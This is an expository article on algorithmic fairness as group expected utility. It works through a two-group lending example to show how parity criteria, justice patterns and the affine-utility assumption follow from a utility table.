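# Algorithmic Fairness as Expected Utility over Decisions and Outcomes, and the Affine-Utility Assumption

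## What does it mean to state fairness as an expected utility?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on machine predictions treat people fairly. A bank may use a predicted chance of repayment to choose whom to lend to, and a judge may use a predicted risk of reoffending to choose whom to release. Much of the field grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk scores far more often than white defendants. The program's makers instead judged fairness by whether a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race, and COMPAS met that standard. Computer scientists soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect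 predictor can meet both standards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts.

Both sides in that dispute compared a rate across groups, and there are many rates to choose from. The philosopher Brian Hedden listed eleven statistical criteria in 2021. Another approach is to compare the average welfare of each group. The analyst assigns a number, which economists call a utility, to how good or bad each possible result is for the people affected, then averages those numbers over everyone in a group. This average, which weights each utility by how often it occurs, is an expected utility.

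### A lender and two groups

The usual example is a lender. For each applicant, the lender makes a decision D, which equals 1 for granting the loan and 0 for refusing it. Nobody knows at the time what the outcome Y will be, which equals 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The lender has only a predicted probability of repayment and a rule, called a policy, for turning predictions into decisions. With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, every applicant ends up in one of four situations.

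Y also applies to the people the lender turns away, since some of them would have repaid. In real lending, nobody observes whether they would have, so analysts have to estimate it. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in one experiment by generating artificial applicants whose chances of repayment they set themselves. For a real dataset of 1,000 German credit applications, they trained a small neural network to estimate those chances, and it classified 72% of the test cases correctly. The following example assumes that Y is known for everyone.

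Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay. The lender approves 50, and 45 of those repay. In group B, 40 would repay. The lender again approves 50, and 30 of those repay.

| Situation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, repays (D = 1, Y = 1) | 45 | 30 |
| Granted, defaults (D = 1, Y = 0) | 5 | 20 |
| Refused, would have repaid (D = 0, Y = 1) | 15 | 10 |
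| Refused, would have defaulted (D = 0, Y = 0) | 35 | 40 |

Three rates come up often in the literature. The selection rate, or approval rate, is the share of a group that gets the loan, which is 50 of 100 in both groups. The true positive rate is the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay it. This is 75% in both groups (45 of 60 in group A and 30 of 40 in group B). The positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 90% in group A (45 of 50) and 60% in group B (30 of 50).

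Each rate has a corresponding fairness criterion, and *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) treats these three criteria as the prototypes. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates, equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. This lender satisfies statistical parity and equality of opportunity but fails predictive parity.

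Gupta and colleagues distinguish three parties with a stake in the policy. The lender is the decision-maker and wants profit. The applicants are the decision subjects, who live with the consequences. The social planner, typically a regulator, judges whether the differences in how well groups of applicants fare are acceptable. The planner can also be hypothetical, used to represent a society's views about distribution. The planner bases this judgment on the applicants' expected utility.

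### The utility table

None of the three rates measures what a loan is worth to the person who gets it. A borrower who repays has usually gained from the loan, while one who defaults may be worse off than before applying. A utility table accounts for this by giving each of the four situations its own value: $v_{11}$, $v_{10}$, $v_{01}$ and $v_{00}$, where the first index is the decision and the second is the outcome.

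Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) filled in such a table for borrowers in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*. Borrowing and repaying is worth +10, because the applicant can use the money as planned. Borrowing and defaulting is worth −5, because the applicant ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow again. Being refused is worth −1 to an applicant who would have repaid, on the assumption that another bank will approve the loan and the applicant mainly loses the time it takes to reapply. It is worth 0 to an applicant who would have defaulted, because it changes little for them.

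These numbers come from a simplified illustration. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a dialogue between experts and borrowers' representatives that would produce such values, but they did not hold one. Gupta and colleagues reused the four values in their synthetic credit experiment and noted that they do not intend such constants as normative prescriptions.

The values also measure only what a person gains or loses through this one decision, not how well off the person was beforehand. They have no natural unit, and only the relative sizes of the benefits and harms matter. Hertweck and colleagues note that shifting and rescaling the whole table does not change which policy comes out best, so 10, −5, −1 and 0 are equivalent to 1, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.

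Let $p_{11}$, $p_{10}$, $p_{01}$ and $p_{00}$ be the shares of group $a$ in the four situations. The expected utility of the group is

$$E[V \mid a] = \sum_{d,y} v_{dy}\, p_{dy} = v_{11}p_{11} + v_{10}p_{10} + v_{01}p_{01} + v_{00}p_{00}.$$

For group A this gives

$$10(0.45) - 5(0.05) - 1(0.15) + 0(0.35) = 4.10,$$

and for group B

$$10(0.30) - 5(0.20) - 1(0.10) + 0(0.40) = 1.90.$$

So a policy with identical approval rates and identical true positive rates leaves the average applicant in group A 2.20 units better off than the average applicant in group B. Repaid loans account for 1.50 of the gap, since there are 45 of them in group A against 30 in group B. Defaults account for another 0.75. The refusals of people who would have repaid pull slightly the other way, by 0.05, because group A has more of them. (It would be a mistake to say that group A does "more than twice as well". Add 10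 to every entry in the table and the gap stays at 2.20, while the ratio falls to about 1.2.)

Most of the gap comes from more people in group A being in a position to benefit from a loan, rather than from the lender's mistakes. A lender with perfect foresight, who approved exactly the people who would repay, would still produce 6.00 for group A and 4.00 for group B. Whether a lender owes anyone anything because of this difference is a moral question that the formula does not settle.

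In the lender's utility table, which follows the example of Hertweck and colleagues, the bank earns the interest if the borrower repays, loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults, and neither gains nor loses if it refuses. At their interest rate of 10%, the bank expects a profit only when the probability of repayment is above 1/1.1, or about 91%. For an applicant with repayment probability $p$, the borrowers' table gives a loan an expected utility of $10p - 5(1-p)$ and a refusal an expected utility of $-p$, so the loan is better for the applicant when $p$ is above 5/16, or about 31%. Between 31% and 91%, the applicant is better off with a loan but the bank is better off refusing. Below 31%, a refusal is better for both, which is easy to overlook if one treats every approval as a benefit.

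### From Harsanyi to machine learning

The idea of judging a social arrangement by average utility is much older than machine learning. The version relevant here comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who sketched it in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and returned to it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He took the theory of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944 and applied it to a moral question. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), Mongin and Pivato credit Harsanyi's two papers with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

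Harsanyi argued that a moral judgement about society should be impartial, and that an impartial judge can be pictured as someone choosing between societies in "complete ignorance of what his own position" in them would be. If this person treats every position as equally likely, choosing a society is like choosing a lottery, and a chooser who is rational in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense ranks lotteries by expected utility. With $n$ people and a $1/n$ chance of being each of them, the expected utility is the average of their utilities. Harsanyi therefore concluded, in a passage reproduced in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, that social welfare is "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society".

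Applying this to one group at a time gives the formula above. A person who knew only that they would be some member of group B would face a 30% chance of a loan they can repay, a 20% chance of a loan they cannot, and so on. Using the borrowers' table, their expected utility would be 1.90.

It is unclear how much moral support the formula gets from Harsanyi's argument. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) finds that neither the step from impartiality to ignorance nor the step from ignorance to equal chances is logically compelling. The philosopher John Rawls, whose "veil of ignorance" is now the common name for such thought experiments, went further and held that the person behind the veil should not reason with probabilities at all. The use of expected utility behind a veil of ignorance therefore comes from Harsanyi, although the term is Rawls's. Baumann and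 colleagues want to detect systematic differences between groups, and they rely on the more modest assumption, standard in the field, that such differences show up as differences in group averages. One can accept this assumption without taking a view on Harsanyi's argument.

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, applied the thought experiment to machine learning. They propose that anyone choosing between predictive models should imagine being one of the people subject to the model's predictions, without knowing which one, and should prefer the model that gives a randomly chosen, risk-averse person the highest expected utility. They wanted to address a weakness of pure equality. In one example, a model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and a second model gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model is better by strict equality,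 even though four of the five people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02.

For yes-or-no predictions, the measure of Heidari and colleagues also reduces to four values, one for each combination of prediction and truth, but they rank the combinations quite differently from the loan table. They define benefit as receiving more than one deserves, so the applicant who would default but gets the loan anyway benefits most. Hertweck and colleagues assign that applicant −5. Heidari and colleagues also average over the whole population without using group membership, although they add that one could extend the approach to groups.

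Baumann and colleagues supplied the group version. They write out the utility table, compute its expected value for each group, and let the user decide who should be compared with whom and what a just distribution would look like. They say that the components were already in the literature, and that their contribution is to combine them into one framework that includes the familiar parity criteria as special cases.

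The welfare view has since spread beyond work on fairness. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that even predictive accuracy is implicitly a welfare function, one in which everyone gets the same utility from a correct prediction and none from a wrong one. In the loan example, this corresponds to a table with $v_{11} = v_{00} = 1$ and $v_{10} = v_{01} = 0$, which yields 0.80 for group A and 0.70 for group B. This table assigns the same welfare to a person whom the lender rightly refuses as to a person who gets a loan and repays it, and hardly any applicant would agree with that.

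### Averaging within a group and comparing between groups

Judging a policy's fairness takes two steps. The inner step averages the four values for each group, weighted by the four shares, to get a single number per group. In the outer step, the planner judges these numbers, here 4.10 and 1.90, together. Gupta and colleagues write the outer step as a function $\mathcal{R}$ of the list of group utilities, and the choice of function depends on the theory of justice.

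An egalitarian planner wants the gap, 2.20, to be as small as possible. A planner who follows the maximin rule, which the field associates with Rawls, wants the worst-off group's utility, 1.90, to be as large as possible. The framework uses this rule only in the outer step, and the inner step still relies on the averaging Rawls objected to. Baumann and colleagues describe two further patterns. A prioritarian planner adds up the group utilities but gives extra weight to the worse-off group, and a sufficientarian planner checks only whether every group reaches some minimum.

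These planners can judge the same change differently. Suppose that the lender became much stricter with group A and approved only 30 of its members, 25 of whom repay. Group A's expected utility would fall to 1.90, and nothing would change for group B. The egalitarian planner would count this as an improvement, because the two groups would now be equal. The maximin planner would be indifferent, since the worst-off would still have 1.90. A prioritarian who counts the worse-off group double would see the weighted total fall from 7.90 to 5.70, and a sufficientarian with a minimum of 1.50 would find both policies acceptable. The egalitarian verdict is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, because the change makes one group worse off and nobody better off.

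The planner also has to decide whose utilities to compare. Baumann and colleagues use the term "claim differentiator" for the feature that identifies people with equal moral claims. If only people who would repay have a claim on the lender, the planner should average over them alone. Under the original policy, that average is 7.25 in both groups, so the gap of 2.20 disappears even though the policy and the table haven't changed.

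Rosenfeld and Xu instead multiply each person's utility by a weight that the planner chooses and take one average over the whole population, so the average itself accounts for distribution. With fixed weights, this method cannot express a preference for equality as such, because the value of a gain to group B would not depend on how group A is doing. Averaging utility and accounting for distribution in separate steps allows such a preference.

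It also shows that the affine-utility assumption applies only to the inner step. Gupta and colleagues assume that each stakeholder's utility is a weighted sum of the joint probabilities plus a constant. Moving one applicant in a group of 100 from "refused, would have repaid" to "granted, repays" therefore raises the group's expected utility by 0.11, however many applicants have already made the same move. In the outer step, the effect of the same gain can depend on who receives it. For the maximin planner, an extra 0.11 changes nothing in group A, but in group B it raises the worst-off group's expected utility from 1.90 to 2.01.

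## How do familiar fairness criteria follow as special cases?

Baumann and colleagues define group fairness as the just distribution of utility among groups. To apply the definition, one must choose the values in the utility table, the relevant groups, a claim differentiator J, and a pattern of justice. Statistical parity, equality of opportunity and predictive parity each correspond to a particular set of these choices, and all three use equality as the pattern.

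For each group $a$, the planner computes

$$E[V \mid J = j, a],$$

which is the expected utility of those members of the group whose claims count. If everyone has the same claim, there is no J and the average covers the whole group. If only people who would repay have a claim, J is the outcome Y, with $j = 1$. If only approved applicants count, J is the decision D, again with $j = 1$. J can also be some other feature. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that come from people's choices but not those that come from their circumstances, so they would use the choices as J, as Hertweck and colleagues point out.

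### Deriving the three criteria

The utility of a single applicant is

$$V = v_{11}DY + v_{10}D(1-Y) + v_{01}(1-D)Y + v_{00}(1-D)(1-Y).$$

For each applicant, one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the formula returns the matching entry of the table.

For statistical parity, suppose that a loan is worth the same amount $g$ whether or not the person repays ($v_{11} = v_{10} = g$), and that a refusal is worth the same amount $r$ either way ($v_{01} = v_{00} = r$). There is no claim differentiator. The formula shrinks to $V = r + (g - r)D$, and the average of D over a group is its approval rate. Equal expected utility then means

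$$\begin{aligned}
r + (g-r)\,P(D=1 \mid A) &= r + (g-r)\,P(D=1 \mid B)\\
(g-r)\,P(D=1 \mid A) &= (g-r)\,P(D=1 \mid B)\\
P(D=1 \mid A) &= P(D=1 \mid B),
\end{aligned}$$

which is statistical parity. The last step divides by $g - r$, so a loan and a refusal must differ in value. (If they didn't, every policy would leave the groups equal.) The gap in expected utility is always $|g - r|$ times the gap in approval rates, so the two measures also agree on how badly a policy falls short.

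For equality of opportunity, only people who would repay have a claim. With $Y = 1$, two of the four products vanish and $V = v_{01} + (v_{11} - v_{01})D$. Equal expected utility means

$$\begin{aligned}
v_{01} + (v_{11}-v_{01})\,P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A) &= v_{01} + (v_{11}-v_{01})\,P(D=1 \mid Y=1, B)\\
P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A) &= P(D=1 \mid Y=1, B),
\end{aligned}$$

provided that $v_{11} \neq v_{01}$. These are the true positive rates. At the lender's rate of 75%, $-1 + 11(0.75)$ gives the 7.25 found earlier for both groups.

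For predictive parity, only approved applicants count. With $D = 1$, the formula becomes $V = v_{10} + (v_{11} - v_{10})Y$, and equal expected utility means

$$\begin{aligned}
v_{10} + (v_{11}-v_{10})\,P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A) &= v_{10} + (v_{11}-v_{10})\,P(Y=1 \mid D=1, B)\\
P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A) &= P(Y=1 \mid D=1, B),
\end{aligned}$$

provided that $v_{11} \neq v_{10}$. These are the positive predictive values. Group A gets $-5 + 15(0.90) = 8.50$ and group B gets $-5 + 15(0.60) = 4.00$, so the lender fails here.

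Statistical parity puts much stronger conditions on the table than the other two criteria. It requires two pairs of equal entries, and the borrowers' table (10, −5, −1, 0) has no equal entries. Equality of opportunity and predictive parity only require two entries to differ, which is true of almost any realistic table. An egalitarian who thinks that only repayers have a claim will arrive at equality of opportunity whatever the exact numbers, because a repayer can only be approved or refused, so the approval rate among repayers determines their average utility.

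All three results require the same utility table for both groups. Gupta and colleagues point out that a wrongful refusal may do more harm to people from disadvantaged groups, who have fewer alternatives. Suppose members of group B lose 5 units from a wrongful refusal instead of 1. The true positive rates are still equal, but the average utility among repayers in group B falls from 7.25 to 6.25.

### The other criteria

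Baumann and colleagues derive five more criteria in the same way. Two of them use rates not yet introduced. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, and the false omission rate is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

| Criterion | Whose utilities count | Condition on the table | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | People alike in some legitimate attribute, such as income | $v_{11} = v_{10} \neq v_{01} = v_{00}$ | not in the example | not in the example |
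| False positive rate parity | Would-be defaulters (J = Y, j = 0) | $v_{10} \neq v_{00}$ | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Equalised odds | Repayers and defaulters, separately (J = Y) | $v_{11} \neq v_{01}$ and $v_{10} \neq v_{00}$ | 75% and 12.5% | 75% and 33.3% |
| False omission rate parity | Refused applicants (J = D, j = 0) | $v_{01} \neq v_{00}$ | 30% | 20% |
| Sufficiency | Approved and refused applicants, separately (J = D) | $v_{11} \neq v_{10}$ and $v_{01} \neq v_{00}$ | 90% and 30% | 60% and 20% |

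Equalised odds and sufficiency each require two equalities, so a single number per group is not enough. Under the lender's policy there is no gap among repayers, but would-be defaulters average −0.63 in group A and −1.67 in group B. A planner scoring this policy must decide how much each gap matters, and Baumann and colleagues say there is no obvious best way to do so. The lender with perfect foresight meets both criteria, but group A is still better off overall.

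### What each criterion takes for granted

Anyone who adopts one of these criteria accepts the choices behind it, knowingly or not. Under statistical parity, a loan counts as equally valuable to someone who will default and someone who will repay, although the two outcomes differ by 15 units in the borrowers' table. The same problem arises whenever a positive decision can cause harm, such as giving a cancer drug that has severe side effects for some patients.

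Equality of opportunity avoids that assumption by leaving out people who would default. The lender gives harmful loans to 5 people in group A and 20 in group B, but the criterion would still hold if the lender gave none. Baumann and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to ignore these consequences. Even if people who won't repay have no claim to a loan, they may still have a claim to protection from a harmful one, and a single claim differentiator covers both claims.

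Under predictive parity, the people whom the lender refuses drop out, and that gives the lender an easy way to comply. Suppose that it approves only 10 people in group B, 9 of whom repay. The positive predictive value is now 90% in both groups, and approved applicants average 8.50 in both. Yet 31 people in group B who would have repaid go without a loan, and the expected utility of the whole group falls from 1.90 to 0.54. In his dissertation, Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, likewise reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. (Conditioning on the decision also causes mathematical trouble, because the policy itself determines who is in the average.)

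### Patterns other than equality

Every criterion so far uses the egalitarian pattern, but Baumann and colleagues also give formulas for the other three patterns. In these formulas, $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the two groups' expected utilities, after applying the claim differentiator if there is one.

To see how the patterns differ, suppose the lender has money for only 100 loans and moves ten of them from group A to group B. Six of the ten people in group A who lose their loans would have repaid, and four of the ten in group B who gain loans repay. Group A's expected utility drops from 4.10 to 3.64, and group B's rises from 1.90 to 2.04.

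| Pattern | Formula | Original policy | Ten loans moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | $U_A = U_B$, or the smallest $\lvert U_A - U_B \rvert$ | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| Maximin | the largest $\min(U_A, U_B)$ | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| Prioritarian, with $k = 2$ | the largest $k\min(U_A, U_B) + \max(U_A, U_B)$ | 7.90 | 7.72 |
| Sufficientarian, with $t = 2$ | $U_A \geq t$ and $U_B \geq t$ | group B fails | both pass |

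The egalitarian, maximin and sufficientarian planners all favour the move. The prioritarian opposes it because group A loses 0.46 and group B gains only 0.14, so the weight $k$ on the worse-off group would have to exceed about 3.3 to make up for the loss. Maximin is the limiting case in which $k$ is infinite. The planner can check equality or a minimum from the results of one policy, but finding the largest value under the maximin or prioritarian rule requires comparing all the policies the lender could have chosen.

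The choice of claim differentiator can reverse these verdicts. If only repayers count, the move lowers group A from 7.25 to 6.15 and raises group B from 7.25 to 8.35. An egalitarian planner would reject it because it creates a gap between the groups, and a maximin planner would reject it because it lowers the position of the worst-off.

Hertweck and colleagues tested this combination of maximin and repayers on the German credit data, comparing women and men. Under the policy that maximised the bank's profit, women who would repay had lower expected utility than men who would repay. The best policy by maximin brought expected utility for both groups close to 10, the maximum, by giving a loan to everyone who could repay. The bank would have lost money under this policy, as it would under most policies on the Pareto frontier, where fairness cannot improve without lowering profit.

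### An earlier unification

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) derived the familiar criteria from a single moral idea before Baumann and colleagues did. Their paper *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, which is separate from their veil-of-ignorance proposal, starts from equality of opportunity as economists understand it. This idea is broader than the fairness criterion of the same name, which requires equal true positive rates. Economists divide the influences on a person's life into circumstances, such as race or family background, and "effort", meaning everything the person can fairly be held accountable for. Opportunities are equal when people with the same effort have the same prospects whatever their circumstances.

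Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as what the person gets minus what the person deserves on the basis of effort. Each criterion then follows from an assumption about what people deserve. Suppose that people deserve a decision $D$ that matches their true outcome $Y$, so that the advantage is $D - Y$. A loan raises a repayer's advantage from −1 to 0 and a defaulter's from 0 to 1. Equal prospects for repayers therefore means equal true positive rates, and for defaulters it means equal false positive rates. Together, these conditions are equalised odds. If everyone deserves the same, the result is statistical parity.

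Sufficiency, which Heidari and colleagues call predictive value parity, requires the less intuitive view that people deserve what the model predicts for them and that the outcome Y is what they actually get. They defend basing desert on risk with the example of drunk driving. The law punishes equally dangerous drivers equally, although only some of them cause an accident, because which ones do is a matter of luck. Since desert now depends on the model, Heidari and colleagues use a luck-egalitarian version of equal opportunity from the economist John Roemer, which compares people by how their effort ranks within their own group. If effort means years of education, the best-educated woman among the applicants should have the same prospects as the best-educated man, even if she has five years and he has seven.

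Their account also gives a moral interpretation of the impossibility results that followed the COMPAS dispute. Under equalised odds, people are accountable for what they actually do, while under sufficiency they are accountable for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these views is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria at once. This makes the impossibility less troubling, but people still have to agree on which view is right, and much of the COMPAS dispute was about that.

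Heidari and colleagues build desert into the quantity they compare, whereas Baumann and colleagues keep utility and claims separate, so a user can record that a default lowers the borrower's utility by 5 units without taking a view on what the borrower deserves. Heidari and colleagues also require the whole distribution of advantage to be the same in both groups, while Baumann and colleagues compare only averages. This makes no difference for the familiar criteria, because each involves a quantity with only two possible values, so its average determines its distribution. With four different values in the table, two groups can have the same average but very different spreads.

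The earlier paper derives only criteria that demand equality, and Baumann and colleagues say that it covers no others. But the paper also discusses maximin as an alternative and proposes a measure based on the expected utility of the worst-off group. Heidari and colleagues tested this measure on crime predictions for 1,994 American communities, using utility functions they made up for the test. A rival method quickly closed the gaps in over- and underprediction between white-majority and other communities but did very poorly on the average utility of the disadvantaged group.

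### What does not fit

The criteria above all compare different groups under one policy, whereas envy-freeness compares the treatments that the same person or group could receive. In the theory of fair division, a division is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) applies this test to the individuals whom an algorithm classifies. Zafar and colleagues had proposed a group version in 2017, in which each group must prefer its own treatment to the treatment it would have received as the other group. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) describes envy-freeness as having no regret about one's group membership before the algorithm decides.

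The lender example shows how far this test can diverge from equality. Suppose the lender approves members of group A whose chance of repayment is above 55% and members of group B whose chance is above 45%. Suppose only 10 members of group B would clear the stricter cut-off, 9 of whom repay. Group B's expected utility would then be 0.54 under group A's cut-off instead of 1.90 under its own, so it has no reason for envy. If the looser cut-off gave group A ten more loans, five of which were repaid, group A's expected utility would rise from 4.10 to 4.40. The better-off group therefore envies the worse-off one. No choice of table, claim differentiator or pattern can express this test, because it compares a group with itself under two different rules.

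*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) proves that its generalised form of group fairness guarantees envy-freeness between people who differ only in a protected attribute such as race. The lender example does not contradict this theorem, because groups A and B also differ in how many of their members would repay.

Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, fits badly because an average doesn't show who receives what. The lender could choose its 45 successful repayers in group A by merit or by surname, and every figure in this section would stay the same. Critics call deliberately exploiting this freedom "fairness gerrymandering." Causal criteria also fit badly, because the four shares don't show whether group membership caused a refusal or was only correlated with it. Counterfactual fairness, for example, requires that a decision would have been the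 same if the person had belonged to another group.

In response, Baumann and colleagues admit only relevant groups, meaning those where membership is a plausible direct or indirect cause of the inequality. Planners can also use narrower groups, such as combinations of race and gender, though moral comparisons become harder as the number of groups grows. Hertweck and colleagues call this a pragmatic solution that rests on an empirical conjecture. They defend it on the grounds that the alternatives require things that are extremely hard to obtain in practice. Individual fairness needs an agreed measure of how similar two people are, and counterfactual fairness needs an agreed causal model.

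The philosopher Robert Nozick's entitlement theory falls outside the framework because it holds that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have legitimately, and we can't determine that from any pattern in the final numbers.

### Justice for individuals or for groups?

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), three of the four people behind the framework, later raised a more basic objection to linking group criteria with theories of justice. Most such theories are about individuals. An egalitarian wants people to be equal, and two groups can have equal averages while their members fare very differently. It is therefore unclear why a comparison of group averages should have anything to do with egalitarianism.

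They answer that no real decision system achieves the ideal distribution, so some people will always get less than they should. Group criteria test whether these deviations fall more heavily on one group. They call this structural injustice. In one of their examples, a teacher grades students who all deserve a B, but gives a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small group. The grades are nearly equal overall, but all the deviations fall on the small group. In the opposite example, a bank clerk decides each loan by tossing a coin. Equally deserving people get very different results, but neither group is at a disadvantage.

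If this is right, replacing "individual" with "group" in a theory of justice can go badly wrong. Take a minimum that people need in order to survive. In one group, 95% are just above it and 5% are so far below that the average falls short. In another, 95% are just below it and 5% are so far above that the average clears it. The sufficientarian rule in the framework passes the second group, where almost everyone is starving, and fails the first. Maximin has a similar defect, since the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average. (The group version of maximin does have some support in Rawls, who illustrated his principle with representative members of social classes.)

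For sufficientarianism, Hertweck and colleagues propose in the 2024 paper that an equal share of each group should reach the minimum. Suppose a borrower reaches the minimum if the lender's decision does not leave them worse off. By the borrowers' table, 80% of group A and 70% of group B reach it, although the framework's rule would pass both groups at any minimum up to 1.90. The corrected criterion still uses an expected utility, but its table has a 1 for everyone who reaches the minimum and a 0 for everyone else. Here that means $v_{11} = v_{00} = 1$ and $v_{10} = v_{01} = 0$, which is the table for predictive accuracy.

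Shares can also be made equal by levelling down, that is, by lowering the higher ones. The 2024 paper therefore considers an alternative that Mittelstadt and colleagues call "levelling up", which requires every group to reach some minimum share and accepts differences above it. Hertweck and colleagues leave open whether equal shares or minimum shares capture structural injustice, since people can reasonably disagree about what the term means.

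For maximin, they suggest two tests based on the worst-off 5%. The first requires members of each group to be equally likely to fall among the worst-off 5% of the whole population. The lender fails because 20 of its 25 defaulters are in group B. The second requires the worst-off 5% within each group to have the same expected utility, and the lender passes, at −5 in both groups. The average utility of a group's worst-off 5% is not a weighted sum of the four shares, because once 5% of the group have defaulted, it stays at −5 however many more people default.

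## What exactly does the affine-utility assumption say?

Most of the group utilities discussed so far are weighted sums of the four shares, but the average utility of a group's worst-off 5% is not. Gupta and colleagues use weighted sums for both the lender and the applicants, and they call this an assumption. They describe it as common in welfare-based work on fairness and cite the veil-of-ignorance paper by Heidari and colleagues.

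An affine function can also add a constant to the weighted sum. This makes no difference here because the four shares always add up to 1, so adding 3 to a group's utility is the same as adding 3 to every entry in its table.

One way to test whether a quantity is affine is to mix two policies. In the lender example, group B's expected utility was 1.90 when the lender approved 50 of its members and 0.54 when it approved 10. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which of these two policies to apply. On average, each of the four shares is halfway between its values under the two policies, and so is the expected utility, at 1.22.

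The average utility of approved applicants fails this test. It is 4.00 under the looser policy and 8.50 under the stricter one, but the coin toss gives 4.75 instead of the midpoint, 6.25, because most of the approved applicants come from the looser policy. So the assumption fits the average over a whole group, or over all its repayers, but not the average over approved applicants, which predictive parity compares.

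### Any four values will do

The assumption places no restriction on the values in the table. This is easy to miss, because "linear" can also describe how utility depends on the decision and the outcome. Baumann and colleagues, for example, list it as a limitation that they only present a utility function that is "linear in Y and D". But when both variables can only be 0 or 1, the formula

$$v(d,y) = v_{00} + (v_{10}-v_{00})\,d + (v_{01}-v_{00})\,y + (v_{11}-v_{10}-v_{01}+v_{00})\,dy$$

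reproduces any four values whatsoever. For the borrowers' table it becomes $-5d - y + 16dy$. The 16 is the difference between what a loan does for a repayer (a gain of 11, from −1 to 10) and what it does for a defaulter (a loss of 5). Leaving out the product term would be a real restriction, since a loan would then have to be worth the same to both. With the product term included, a more complex utility function has to bring in something besides D and Y. Baumann and colleagues mention two such extensions, a separate table for each group and a separate utility function for each person.

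Heidari and colleagues prove an equivalent result. They wanted benefits to be linear in the model's prediction because this keeps their fairness constraint convex, which makes the training problem easy to solve. They show that for yes-or-no predictions, any benefit function can be written in this form, because the prediction takes only two values among people with the same true outcome, and a straight line can pass through any two points. In the loan example, the lines are $-1 + 11d$ for repayers and $-5d$ for defaulters.

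They also assume that people are risk-averse. A benefit $b$ gives a utility of $b^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of benefit adds less utility than the one before. The affine form still holds because the power applies to each person's benefit before any averaging. In their experiment on the COMPAS data, the benefit is 0 for a person the model wrongly classes as likely to reoffend, 1 for anyone it classes correctly, and 1.5 for a person it wrongly classes as unlikely to reoffend. With $\alpha = 0.8$, one of the settings they used, the 1.5 becomes about 1.38 and the other values stay the same. The new table of values may favour a different model, since mistakes in a person's favour now count for less, but the average is still a weighted sum of the four shares.

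Applying a curve after averaging is different. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, imagine someone behind the veil of ignorance who first learns which group they belong to and only later learns everything else about themselves. This person may dislike the risk about their group more than the risk about everything else, so Liang and Lu compute each group's expected utility in the usual way, apply a concave function to it, and average the results across groups. If the function is the square root and groups A and B are equally large, the lender's original policy scores $(\sqrt{4.10} + \sqrt{1.90})/2 \approx 1.70$. Giving both groups 3.00, the same average, would score 1.73.

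The nonlinearity here is in how the planner compares groups, and each group's utility is still affine. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) also has a nonlinear comparison between groups. It combines a linear measure of predictive performance with a fairness penalty that is quadratic in the groups' rates. The combined measure is not affine in those rates, but that doesn't determine whether the welfare of the people in each group is affine.

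### What has to be true of people's welfare

Let $\bar v_{dy}$ be the average utility of the members of group $a$ who end up with decision $d$ and outcome $y$. Then

$$E[V \mid a] = \sum_{d,y} p_{dy}\,\bar v_{dy}.$$

This is true whatever people's utilities are, because one can always compute an overall average from the averages of its parts. The assumption only gets its content from treating the four averages as fixed numbers that stay the same when the lender changes its policy. Four conditions are enough to justify that:

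1. People value a risky prospect at its expected utility. For an applicant who would repay, a 50% chance of a loan is worth 4.5, halfway between 10 and −1.
2. The average value within each situation does not change with the policy. If the lender starts approving people who want smaller loans, a repaid loan must still be worth 10 on average.
3. A person's welfare depends only on their own decision and outcome. A borrower who repays gets the same value whether or not the neighbours also got loans.
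4. The values do not depend on the procedure or on how people respond to the policy. A refusal is equally bad with or without an explanation, and applicants don't spend money on looking more creditworthy.

(The conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, since two violations could happen to cancel out.)

The fourth condition also has to cover the outcomes. If a stricter policy led some applicants to improve their finances, the number who would repay would depend on the policy. The shares would then no longer change with the policy in the simple way that the coin toss requires, even if every entry in the table stayed the same.

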